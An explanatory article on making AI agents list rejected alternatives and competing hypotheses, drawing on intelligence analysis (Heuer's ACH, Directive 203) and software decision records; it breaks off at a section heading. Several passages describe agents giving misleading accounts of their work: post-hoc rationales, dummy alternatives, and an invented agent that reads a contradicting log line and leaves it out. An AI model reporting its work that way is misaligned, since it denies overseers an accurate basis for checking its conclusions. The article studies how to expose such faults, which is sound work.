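# Requiring AI agents to present rejected alternatives and competing hypotheses

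## What the agent is asked to show

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps with little human help, calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. Its final product, the deliverable, may be a report, a plan, a diagnosis or a change to a program, and it usually contains one answer. Some developers now also require the agent to list the explanations and courses of action it discarded and to give a rejection reason for each. The practice has two older models: the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method from intelligence work, and the architecture decision records that software teams keep.

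Some products already require agents to present alternatives or competing hypotheses. Microsoft's agent for diagnosing faults in cloud services has a mode called *Deep Investigation*, in which it forms two to four hypotheses about the cause, tests them, and displays each one as validated, invalidated or inconclusive. GitHub's Spec Kit, a toolkit for building software with agents, includes a planning template (Microsoft, 2025) that has the agent write down a decision, the rationale and the alternatives considered.

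### Answers that no test can settle

For many deliverables such a list would add little. If an agent writes a function that sorts names, a programmer can run it on test cases to see whether it works. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as an example of a task that is slow to solve but quick to check, and a novel diet as an example of the opposite, since anyone can propose one in a sentence but evaluating it would take years. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines verifiability as the difficulty and cost of validating an outcome. It puts open-ended research at the low end, where the delegator needs either an agent they can trust or expensive oversight. It treats subjectivity, the extent to which success is a matter of preference, separately. A design choice is often both hard to verify and subjective, because nobody builds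 the rejected designs and the judgment depends partly on what the team values.

A diagnosis can be tested by applying the fix and seeing whether the trouble stops, but that test comes after the decision, and the trouble may stop for some other reason. Comparing the wording of a diagnosis with a known answer doesn't help much either. In one case from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of cloud-service incidents, a model correctly identified file upload as the broken component but blamed a generic backend fault. The real cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic among servers. Scores based on shared wording can still rate such an answer highly, because it repeats the symptoms correctly. The opposite problem appears in *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, where an agent correctly diagnosed a mismatch between two configuration settings without ever verifying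 it directly. Even a correct answer doesn't establish that the agent had good grounds for it, so the reader has to assess the agent's reasoning too.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent case. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two unpublished papers under submission to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a budget for computing hardware. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as if for the conference. The agents did all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Both graders still rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

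The graders accepted the agents' first ideas, which resembled their own early approaches, but objected to how the agents discarded them. One agent had to design a detector that would warn when the data fed to a model for tables no longer resembled the data the model was built for. It considered six approaches, abandoned them all within fourteen hours, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". The other agent, which studied the personas of language models, planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It saw some basic positive results from the first, disregarded the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours.

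Rerunning the code would not have revealed any of this, since it reproduced every result in the papers. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only two papers, the graders knew that agents had written them, and the core team discloses that it is sceptical about runaway AI self-improvement. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed one of them towards its negative result. However, a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether requiring a list of discarded hypotheses would have helped, but they found that readers most needed to check how the agents had discarded hypotheses.

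### A payment failure, with and without the alternatives

Take an invented example. Failed payments rise one afternoon at an online shop, and an agent investigates. The shop released a new version of its software at 14:10 that day. The agent blames the release and recommends undoing it. Without alternatives, the deliverable might read:

> Failed payments rose this afternoon. Cause: the 14:10 release, which changed the checkout page. Recommendation: undo the release.

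With alternatives, the same agent might hand over this:

| Question | Entry | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the cause? | The 14:10 release | Adopted | It changed the checkout page that afternoon |
| What is the cause? | An outage at the payment provider | Rejected | The provider's status page lists no incident |
| What is the cause? | A surge in traffic | Rejected | Visitor numbers look normal |
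| What should the shop do? | Undo the release | Recommended | Quick, and it restores a version that worked |
| What should the shop do? | Switch to another provider | Rejected | Takes hours, and the provider is not at fault |
| What should the shop do? | Add server capacity | Rejected | Costs money, and the servers have room to spare |

The agent also opened the payment log, which shows that the failures began at 14:02, eight minutes before the release. Neither version of the deliverable mentions this.

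The short version is coherent, and a busy engineer could easily accept it. The long version is no more accurate, but it gives the engineer claims to check. An outage or a surge could have started at any time, whereas the release could only have caused failures after 14:10, so the obvious question is when the failures started. The engineer can also challenge weak reasons, such as one that relies on a provider's status page, which may be slow to update. The log line, once found, rules out the release as the cause of the first failures but leaves both the outage and the surge possible.

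Microsoft uses a similar case to illustrate its own agent. An ordering page returns errors, and the first hypothesis is that a recent deployment broke something. The agent rules this out on timing, because the last deployment was three days earlier and the error rate had been stable until thirty minutes before. It then finds the database at 98% of its allotted capacity and traces the fault to a missing index. The example shows what a useful reason for rejecting a hypothesis looks like: a fact that counts against the hypothesis and that someone else can look up. Because it is a vendor's illustration, it isn't evidence that the agent usually gets the timing right.

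### Competing hypotheses and rejected options

The table above contains two kinds of entries, and treating them alike causes much confusion. A competing hypothesis is a claim about what is the case. It explains the same facts as the hypothesis the agent adopted but conflicts with it. The hypotheses in a well-drawn set exclude one another, so at most one is true, and all may be false if the real cause is missing from the set. Causes can also occur together. A surge in traffic might itself bring down the payment provider, for example, and Microsoft allows for an agent confirming more than one root cause. If such a combination is plausible, it needs its own entry.

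A rejected option is a course of action that the agent could have taken or recommended but did not. Options are possible answers to the question "what should be done?", and several may be acceptable at once. The shop could add capacity and switch provider on the same afternoon. An engineer who doubts that the release is to blame might even be justified in undoing it, if doing so is quick and easy to reverse.

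An agent should reject a hypothesis because of evidence against it, but it can reject an option because of its cost, the time it takes, its risks or a poor fit with the agent's aims. If the agent had dismissed the provider outage because switching provider takes hours, it would have given a reason not to switch but no evidence against an outage.

Existing formats tend to cover competing hypotheses better than alternative actions, or the reverse. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a structured record for agents that diagnose faults. It includes a reason for rejecting each discarded hypothesis and a pointer to the step that ruled it out. Remedies go in a separate field, which in the worked example contains three recommendations and no discarded ones. *The Decision Packet* (2026), a practitioner's format for choices that an agent refers to a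 human, is built around options. Each row lists a recommendation, its evidence, the available choices, and the consequences of accepting or declining the recommendation. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, had models rank possible faults and justify each one, but their format does not require the model to explain why it ranked the first above the second.

### Caveats, confidence figures and traces

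Agents also hand over three other things that can look like substitutes for the list, most commonly a set of caveats. A caveat weakens a claim without naming a competing one. For example, "the logs may be incomplete" doesn't give the shop's engineer another cause to investigate. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied wrote many caveats. When automated reviewers criticised the soundness of their research, the agents narrowed their claims and added qualifications but mostly kept the same approach. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, found it "dense and heavily hedged".

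A confidence figure has a different gap, which is that it doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among other causes. If the agent is 80% confident that the release caused the failures, the remaining 20% could belong almost entirely to the provider outage, in which case somebody should phone the provider now, or it could be spread over causes that nobody has thought of, in which case the call is less likely to help.

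An option that the agent never pursued may leave no mark in the trace, which is the stored record of the agent's steps, tool calls, outputs and files. This limits the trace as a substitute, even though its completeness makes it look like the strongest one. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who has an agent look up the price of a school trip to an aquarium. The teacher reviews the agent's actions and confirms that the price matches the website. The price is still wrong for this class because the agent had assumed that all the children were state residents, and the record of its actions did not show what the price would be otherwise.

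Traces are also a poor record of why an agent made a choice. In the user research for *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), one participant had an explanation alongside each of the agent's steps but complained that the agent did not explain why it chose one option when there were several. Vispute and Kadam illustrate the general problem with two imagined runs of a diagnostic agent that have identical tool calls. The agent checks a component in one run because it is working down a list, and in the other because an error message pointed there.

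### Three views of the list

On the optimistic view, a list of alternatives exposes bad judgement that a single answer conceals. Some agents in *Cloud-OpsBench* settled on a plausible hypothesis after inspecting one abnormal component and never checked the others. If an agent has to explain why it rejected the provider outage, readers can at least see when the reason is weak. Readers may also need prompting to consider alternatives. In an experiment with 48 participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people reviewing an agent's data analysis rarely proposed specific alternative choices, and relied less on extreme results when they saw several analyses side by side.

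Sceptics regard the list as decoration. A language model can write fluent reasons for rejecting almost anything, including reasons written after the choice to justify it (a post-hoc rationale). It can also fill the list with dummy alternatives, options included only because they are sure to lose. Vispute and Kadam, who want such records, concede that an agent may give an account that differs from how it actually decided, and may fill the required fields with plausible but empty text. *The Decision Packet* similarly warns, from practice, that software can check that every field has an entry, but that this does not show the proposal is a good idea. On this view, the longer payment report is worse than the short one because the same wrong diagnosis now appears to have been tested against alternatives.

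The remaining view is that the list's value depends on how it is produced. An agent that writes its alternatives from memory, after reaching a conclusion it has to defend, is poorly placed to be fair to them. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a different procedure for diagnosing software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles. Several analyst agents work in parallel sessions from the same neutral record of the incident, and the one that looks for a recent code change to blame must abstain unless it finds evidence of one. Pointers to the agent's steps also help, because they give readers a quick way to find faults in the list. In Vispute and Kadam's own example, the agent rejects a network failure because "all nodes" are "reachable", and cites a step that consists of a name lookup. A name lookup returns the addresses of machines without contacting them, so the step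 does not support the reason.

These views differ on three questions. The first is whether the stated reasons decided the choice, or whether the agent would have blamed the release whatever it found out about the provider. The second is whether having to list alternatives improves the answer, so that an agent that must consider an outage is more likely to notice the 14:02 line. The third is whether readers notice when a reason is bad or when the true explanation is missing from the list. Readers might catch a bad reason even if it played no part in the agent's choice. For example, the agent might add the provider outage only after it had made up its mind, and an engineer who reads the entry might still phone the provider and ask when the trouble began.

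## The case from intelligence analysis: competing hypotheses side by side

Richards Heuer was a CIA operations officer from 1951 to 1975 and then moved to the agency's analytical branch to work on methods, according to the CIA's obituary, *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*. He developed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for analysts with especially hard problems. His book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986, which draw on psychological research into how people judge from incomplete information. *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) still describes his work as widely influential.

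### Why a good fit is not enough

Heuer started from a habit he had noticed among analysts. In the chapter *Strategies for Analytical Judgment*, he describes an analyst who picks the explanation that seems most likely, sorts information by whether it supports that explanation, and accepts the explanation if the fit is reasonable. Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which means taking the first answer that is good enough instead of comparing all the answers to find the best. Heuer relies on his own experience and on conversations with analysts, and gives no figures on how often they worked this way.

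Looking only for evidence that fits a favoured explanation is risky because that evidence often fits rival explanations as well. Heuer's example is a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness the patient has. Many warning signs of a military attack would also appear if the other side were bluffing to apply diplomatic pressure. An analyst who looks only for signs of an attack will find plenty and grow more confident without having learned whether the other side is bluffing.

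Heuer also cites an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, who asked 29 people to find the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. They could propose other sequences and learn whether each one followed the rule. The rule was any three ascending numbers, but people tended to think of a narrower one, such as ascending even numbers, and to propose sequences that fitted it. Only six were right the first time they thought they had the answer, and in a later repetition none of 51 were. To test the even-number idea, they needed to try a sequence like 3, 5, 9, which would break the rule if the idea was correct. The puzzle is unusually hard because 2, 4, 6 fits so many rules, and the participants were people, not language models. However, the agents in *Cloud-OpsBench* that stopped after inspecting one abnormal component had also accepted the first explanation that fitted.

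The remedy is to compare several hypotheses at once. Few people can keep in their heads how every item of evidence bears on three, five or seven explanations, so Heuer puts the hypotheses and evidence in a matrix. The matrix also leaves an audit trail that shows others what evidence the analyst used and how the analyst interpreted it. Two people who disagree can find the exact entry they disagree about.

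The book's eighth chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, concludes that a written argument for a judgment is incomplete unless it also discusses the alternatives the analyst considered and why the analyst rejected them. This conclusion applies directly to an agent's deliverable. The chapter adds that analysts seldom included such a discussion. Alternatives made reports longer, many analysts thought they made the argument less persuasive, and a reader might seize on a rejected alternative as a good idea.

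Heuer offers little evidence that the method produces better answers. The chapter calls it "proven" but reports no trial. The book does cite a review by Frank Stech, who found three accounts of successful wartime analysis that were detailed enough to show how the analysts had reasoned. In all three, the analysts had tested competing hypotheses against each other. Three successes can't establish much without comparable accounts of failures, because the analysts who failed may also have tested competing hypotheses.

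### The eight steps

Heuer's procedure runs as follows:

1. List the possible hypotheses. People with different backgrounds should suggest them together, and nobody should judge a suggestion until all of them are on the table. There is no correct number, but more than seven may be unmanageable.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. These include the analyst's own assumptions, and anything that ought to be visible if a hypothesis were true but isn't.
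3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and work along its row, asking how consistent it is with each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and move evidence that does not help to choose between them to a separate list.
5. Work down each column and draw tentative conclusions, trying to disprove each hypothesis instead of confirming it.
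6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if those items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

Heuer considers step 3 perhaps the most important. He also thinks analysts are most likely to skip it, because people naturally take their favourite hypothesis and go through all the evidence for it. Besides helping with forecasting, step 8 makes it harder for analysts to explain an event away when it happens, because they have already said it would change their minds.

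Heuer distinguishes unproven hypotheses, which merely lack supporting evidence, from disproved ones, which have evidence against them. He says analysts should reject only the disproved ones. His example is India's nuclear test of 1998. The US intelligence community had reported no indication that India would test soon, but there would also have been no indication if India was hiding its preparations. Heuer argues that ACH would have made analysts consider that possibility. This is plausible, though he was writing after the test, when the right hypothesis was easy to identify.

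The agent in the payment example made a similar mistake when it rejected a provider outage because the status page was clean. Heuer advises analysts who are tempted to write that there is no evidence of something to ask whether they could realistically expect to see that evidence if the thing were true. If the provider takes an hour to update its page, an engineer could not yet expect to see an outage there.

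### A matrix for the payment failure

Heuer let analysts choose their own notation, such as pluses and minuses or letters. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a scale for rating evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent with a hypothesis) through 0 (neutral or irrelevant) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

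The rule can rank a weakly supported hypothesis above a strongly supported one. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five items of evidence, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks first even though four items strongly support A.

Here is the payment failure on the same scale, with the line from the payment log added:

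| Evidence | Release | Provider outage | Traffic surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed payments rose this afternoon | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The release changed the checkout page | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| The provider's status page lists no incident | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Visitor numbers look normal | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Failures began at 14:02, before the 14:10 release | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| **Sum of the negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | **−2** |

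The provider outage now ranks first. It gets −1 rather than −2 for the status page because the page may be out of date. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) describes a version of ACH in which analysts handle such doubts separately, by rating each item's credibility and relevance before comparing it with the hypotheses. The first row is the same in every column, so the analyst would remove it under step 4.

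Without the log line, the release would score 0, the outage −1 and the surge −2, so the matrix would support the agent's original diagnosis. The matrix can't correct for evidence that the agent leaves out, and in the example the agent had read the log and left it out. Step 2 offers some protection because the analyst asks what should be visible if each hypothesis were true. If the release caused the failures, they should start after 14:10. Writing this down gives the agent, and any engineer who reads it, a reason to look up the start time.

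### What makes evidence diagnostic

Evidence is diagnostic if it is more probable under some hypotheses than under others. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if another is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help choose between the two. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the evidence helps.

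Bayes' rule shows how such evidence should change a belief. Start with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence comes in. Multiply it by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. Then divide by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses, so that the results, called posteriors, add up to 1:

> posterior = (prior × probability of the evidence under the hypothesis) ÷ (sum of the same product over every hypothesis)

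Suppose that, before opening the log, the shop's engineer gives the release a 0.6 probability of having caused the failures, an outage 0.3 and a surge 0.1. The engineer then learns that the failures began before the release. If the release were to blame, this would be very unlikely but still possible, because a clock could be wrong or the new version could have reached some servers early. The engineer therefore puts the probability of such early failures at 0.05 if the release were the cause. An outage or a surge could easily have started before 14:10, so the engineer puts the probability at 0.6 if an outage were the cause and 0.5 if a surge were.

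| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of failures starting before the release | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Provider outage | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Traffic surge | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The release goes from twice as probable as an outage to one sixth as probable. The likelihood ratio accounts for the whole change. It is 0.6 divided by 0.05, or 12, which moves the odds of an outage relative to the release from 1 to 2 to 6 to 1. The ratio between an outage and a surge is only 1.2, so the same log line does little to distinguish them, and the engineer needs other evidence, such as the visitor numbers.

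Suppose the rise in failed payments has a probability of 0.9 under each of the three hypotheses. Multiplying each prior by 0.9 gives 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, which add up to 0.9. Dividing by that total gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, exactly the priors. Any other shared probability would cancel out in the same way. An agent could therefore add twenty such facts to its report, all true and all consistent with its diagnosis, without making the diagnosis any more probable.

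Nobody at the shop would know these probabilities to two decimal places. But an engineer can often tell that an item is much more likely under one explanation than another, and step 3 requires only this rough comparison.

### Objections to the scoring, and the replies

Mandel and colleagues, who found that ACH did not make British analysts more accurate, regard the scoring rule as indefensible because it discards evidence in favour of a hypothesis. Whether the rule ranks the hypotheses wrongly in their example depends on how strongly the negative ratings count against them. Suppose the ratings 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 stand for probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 that the evidence would appear if the hypothesis were true, and the five items are independent under each hypothesis. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 0.066 for A and 0.026 for B. The evidence then favours A by 2.5 to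 1, so the rule ranks them in the wrong order. However, if −2 stands for 0.02, A's figure falls to about 0.013 and the evidence favours B by 2 to 1. Ignoring positive ratings is therefore least harmful when a strongly negative rating comes close to refuting the hypothesis.

Such near-refutations are uncommon in intelligence work. Mandel and colleagues suggest that the rule may come from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that evidence can falsify a universal claim but never prove it. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. One fact rarely disproves a hypothesis about a particular event, such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon. Heuer concedes that evidence usually makes a hypothesis less likely without eliminating it. He argues that this limitation weakens the conclusions an analyst can draw from trying to eliminate hypotheses, but doesn't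 justify trying to confirm them.

His reply is good advice on what to look for, but it doesn't settle how to add up the evidence afterwards, since an analyst can search hard for facts against the favourite hypothesis and then count everything found. A better defence of the rule is psychological. Dhami and colleagues (2019) list choosing hypotheses by inconsistent evidence alone as one way ACH is designed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. If analysts give supporting evidence too much weight, ignoring it may be a crude correction, though experiments are needed to test whether it corrects by the right amount.

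Mandel and colleagues also object that ACH does nothing to make analysts consider base rates, meaning how common each explanation was before the new evidence. If the shop's records showed that releases cause most of its payment failures, that would be a good reason to suspect the release, but the matrix has no separate place for it. Heuer does tell analysts to list their assumptions and background knowledge along with the evidence, so the records could have their own row. Under the usual scoring, though, the analyst would probably give the release a positive rating in that row and then ignore it. Bayes' rule does account for base rates, through the prior.

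They also object that "consistent" has no clear definition. It could mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, or just a feeling that the two go together. The two probabilities can differ widely. For example, the probability of a clean status page during an outage might be 0.5, because the provider is slow to update it, while the probability of an outage given a clean page is tiny, because outages are rare. The obvious fix is to use the first meaning. Mandel and colleagues note that a British government handbook tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and Heuer suggests putting that probability in each cell where it would help. An analyst who does this in every cell and adds priors has most of the inputs to Bayes' rule, and so has no reason to keep counting minuses.

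Analysts who agree about the evidence can still rank hypotheses differently. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who all find five items of evidence mildly inconsistent with hypothesis A and three items more strongly inconsistent with hypothesis B. All three give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5, and differ only in how readily they use −2. The first gives B three ratings of −2, for a total of −6, and so ranks A first. The second gives B two ratings of −2 and one of −1, which produces a tie. The third never goes beyond −1, so gives B a total of −3 and ranks it first. (The paper reverses the first and third results, but its point holds.) If two agents, or two runs of the same agent, differed in this way, a reader could mistake their rating habits for a disagreement about the facts.

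Heuer anticipated part of this criticism. He calls the ranking by minuses only rough, because some evidence matters more than other evidence, and says that the analyst, not the matrix, must decide. In his view, if the analyst disagrees with the result, an important factor must be missing from the matrix, and the analyst should add it. This makes the method more sensible but also easier to skew, since analysts can keep adding factors until the result matches their view. Another common reply from intelligence professionals, according to Mandel and colleagues, is that the techniques are imperfect but organisations can't just do nothing. Mandel and colleagues answer that there are alternatives, such as averaging the judgments of several analysts.

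All of these objections apply to the total at the bottom of the matrix, but few apply to the rows. An engineer can ignore the total in an agent's report and still use the start-time row to check whether the release could have caused failures at 14:02. Developers who want agents to use ACH would do better to ask for the rows, with a probability or a short reason in each cell, than for a score.

### Faults that a matrix can expose

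The easiest fault to see in a matrix is evidence that looks impressive but doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses, because the entries in its row are all the same. This fault is much harder to spot in ordinary prose. An agent that blames the release might report that the error rate tripled, that customers complained and that many orders failed at the last step, and each fact would appear to strengthen the case. In a matrix, the agent would also have to rate each fact against an outage and a surge, which would show that the facts fit all three explanations.

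A matrix can also show that the agent held the hypotheses to unequal standards. In its original report, the agent at least briefly checked the two rivals against evidence that could have counted against them, but it never did this for the release. In a matrix of the original evidence, the release has no negative ratings. That could mean that the release is the cause or that the agent never looked for evidence against it, and an engineer who sees the matrix knows to ask which.

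Sometimes a conclusion depends on a single item of evidence. Suppose the engineer has taken the log line into account and now adds the other two observations, treating all three as independent under each hypothesis. Normal visitor numbers have a probability of 0.9 if the cause is the release or an outage, but 0.1 if it is a surge. A clean status page has a probability of 0.9 if the cause is the release or a surge. If the provider is slow to update the page, so that a clean page has a probability of 0.5 during an outage, an outage ends up at 0.74, the release at 0.22 and a surge at 0.04. If the provider is quick, so that this probability is 0.05, the release leads with 0.66, followed by an outage at 0.22 and a surge at 0.12. The most likely cause therefore depends on how fast the provider updates its status page, which the agent never checked. Step 6 is meant to find such items, and a phone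 call to the provider could answer this question.

The second of those results should also make the engineer suspect that a hypothesis is missing. The release leads there only because it had the highest prior. The three observations together have a probability of about 0.04 under the release, 0.03 under an outage and 0.045 under a surge, so none of the hypotheses explains them well. In the matrix, if the provider is quick to update its status page, the outage's rating for that page moves to −2, and all three hypotheses tie at −2. When every column contains strong evidence against its hypothesis, the true cause may be one that nobody listed, such as an expired security certificate. The calculation can't reveal this, because it divides all the probability among the listed hypotheses. The reader can see from the matrix that a hypothesis may be missing, but still has to work out what it is.

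### What Directive 203 requires

ACH was optional at first. According to Mandel and colleagues, this changed after the September 11 attacks in 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, both of which reviewers attributed partly to intelligence failures. A 2004 law made structured techniques, the family of methods that includes ACH, compulsory in US intelligence production. The US government's guide to these techniques calls ACH highly effective, but Mandel and colleagues point out that it cites no evidence for this.

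The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for finished reports in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive contains nine standards for how analysts should handle evidence and argument. Later amendments concern annual training in the standards and an office for complaints about analysis.

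The fourth of the nine standards covers the analysis of alternatives, which ODNI defines as the systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses to explain events, explore near-term outcomes and imagine possible futures. Reports should "identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses", especially when the main judgment is very uncertain or complex, or when an unlikely event could have a large impact. For each alternative, they should discuss factors such as its assumptions, its likelihood or its implications for US interests. They should also name indicators that, if detected, would make an alternative more or less likely, much as in Heuer's last step.

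Other standards in the directive support this one. Analysts should state any assumption that an argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong, and acknowledge significant contrary information. They must also express probability in fixed terms, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent. An analyst using the posteriors calculated from the log line alone would call the provider outage likely and the other two causes very unlikely.

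The directive does not prescribe ACH, a matrix or any minimum number of hypotheses. The report of the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) describes the directive as setting out what characteristics analysis should have, not how to do it. ODNI also lets agencies apply the standards in a way that suits a report's purpose, sources, deadline and readers, so a short warning need not contain the same discussion as a long assessment. Heuer wanted analysts to give a reason for rejecting each alternative, but the standard, under which reports should assess the alternatives, does not explicitly require this. A developer who copied its wording into an agent's instructions would have to add that requirement.

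Directive 203 also gives little guidance on rejected options. The alternatives it covers are explanations and forecasts, and it forbids analysts to let policy preferences influence their judgments. Under such a rule, an analyst at the shop could report that an outage is likely and explain what it would mean for the business, but the standard on alternatives would not require the analyst to compare switching provider with undoing the release.

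## The case from software design: a record of the options rejected

Directive 203 leaves aside the problem of how to record courses of action that nobody took, but software teams have had to deal with it. Code is a poor record of them. If a program uses one kind of database, nothing in the code shows that the team also considered two others. arc42, a template for documenting software designs, warns that developers can often see a decision in the source code but not the reason for it. *The Decision View's Role in Software Architecture Practice* likewise argues for writing decisions down because they are hard to reconstruct from the finished software.

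Michael Nygard coined the term "architecture decision record" (ADR) in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). He describes a newcomer to a project who doesn't know the reasons for a puzzling decision. The newcomer can accept it blindly, which is fine while the decision remains valid, but a team that accepts many decisions this way becomes afraid to change anything. The newcomer can also reverse the decision blindly, but that may damage something it was protecting.

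Suppose the online shop's software waits thirty seconds before retrying a failed payment. A new engineer could easily shorten the wait to make checkout faster, without knowing that the team had rejected a shorter wait because the payment provider blocks shops that retry too quickly.

Teams also lose time looking for reasons that nobody wrote down. In an experience report for the Agile Alliance, Joe Runde recalls spending his first two months at IBM reading through requirements and contacting people by chat, email and phone to find out what his team could build. His colleague Michael Keeling adds that the team made many design decisions in isolation.

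### What the templates require

People were recording rejected options long before Nygard. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes two older traditions. Issue-based information systems set out the positions people took on a question and the arguments for and against each, while design space analysis records questions, options and criteria. Tyree and Akerman (2005), in *Architecture decisions*, argued that documenting major decisions would make a software design clearer to everyone with a stake in it. Their templates explicitly included the rationale, assumptions and consequences, according to *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026). The assumptions are especially useful to later readers, because a decision needs another look if one of its assumptions proves false.

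Nygard's format has five parts: title, context, decision, status and consequences. None is specifically for alternatives, so a writer can complete all five without mentioning any. The context describes the pressures on the project in neutral terms, and the decision describes the team's response. A writer can still mention a rejected option in these parts. For example, Nygard's article is itself laid out as a decision record, and its context section explains why large specification documents fail.

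Nygard wanted each record to be one or two pages long because he thought nobody reads large documents or keeps them up to date. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* says such short records became popular with agile teams because they take little effort, but finds them less suitable for moderately or highly complex decisions. Readers often need the rejected alternatives most for those decisions.

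MADR's *Markdown Any Decision Records* is a template that dates from 2017 and adds a required list of options. Its name refers to Markdown, a simple way of formatting plain text. This is how its full version compares with Nygard's format:

| Content | Nygard's format | MADR's full template |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | Context | Context and problem statement |
| Criteria for choosing | No separate field | Decision drivers, optional |
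| Options considered | No field | Required list |
| The choice | Decision | Decision outcome, required |
| Reason for the choice | No separate field | Required, after the word "because" |
| Arguments about each option | No field | Pros and cons, optional |
| Consequences | A main part of the record | Optional |
| When to reopen the decision | No field | A prompt in an optional section |

For the last row, Nygard expected readers to see when a decision needed changing by comparing the recorded context with the project's current situation. This can work if the context is complete, but readers still have to work out which changes matter.

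MADR doesn't require a reason for rejecting each option. The writer must list the options and justify the chosen one, but can delete the section on pros and cons. In MADR's own example, a team choosing between three software testing tools picks JUnit5, which it calls a standard framework. It rejects the other two together, saying their features don't outweigh the drawback of depending on another piece of software. A later reader can't tell which features the team considered, or whether either tool was nearly chosen.

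*The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled* (Olaf Zimmermann, publishing as ZIO, 2022) gives a better example. Zimmermann chooses to divide a system into layers and rejects two other designs, one organised around the flow of data and the other around the flow of control, because nothing about the system suggests either. If the system later turns into a chain of data-processing steps, a reader will know that this reason no longer holds.

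Zimmermann also advises teams to list only options that could solve the stated problem, and to keep them at the same level of abstraction. He has seen records that compare a technology with a product, and records that include pseudo-alternatives, which he says do not help. At the shop, "switch to another payment provider" and "become more reliable" would not belong in the same list, because the second is a goal that the first might help achieve.

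### The payment failure as a decision record

Suppose the shop's agent had taken account of the log line from 14:02 and concluded that an outage at the payment provider was the likely cause. It could then hand over this record, which adds a reversal condition to each rejected option:

> **Problem:** Payments have been failing since 14:02, probably because of an outage at the payment provider. What should the shop do now?
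>
> **Decision:** The shop will keep its current release and provider, phone the provider, and ask customers to try again later.
>
> **Reason:** The provider's past outages all ended within an hour, and the shop can do nothing to end this one sooner.
>
> **Status:** Proposed at 15:00.

| Rejected option | Reason for rejecting it | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|
| Undo the 14:10 release | The failures began eight minutes before it | The log's clock was at least eight minutes slow, or some servers had the new version by 14:02 |
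| Switch to another provider | It takes three hours, longer than any past outage | The provider expects the outage to last more than another three hours |

The agent can write a reversal condition by finding the facts its reason depends on and stating what would make the reason fail. The case against undoing the release depends on the order of two events, so a slow clock would undermine it. The release would then be the most likely cause again, and undoing it is quick. With a condition such as "reopen if circumstances change", the engineer would not know what to check.

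The entry about switching providers shows why a recommendation needs a record separate from the diagnosis. If the provider confirms an outage and expects it to last all night, the agent's diagnosis was right but its recommendation is now wrong. The matrix in the previous section would then rate the outage hypothesis even higher, but nothing in it would prompt the engineer to switch.

These conditions can be recorded in MADR under its prompt about when to revisit a decision, but that prompt applies to the decision as a whole. A developer who wants an agent to give a condition for each rejected option would have to add a field like the last column above.

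### How the requirement reached coding agents

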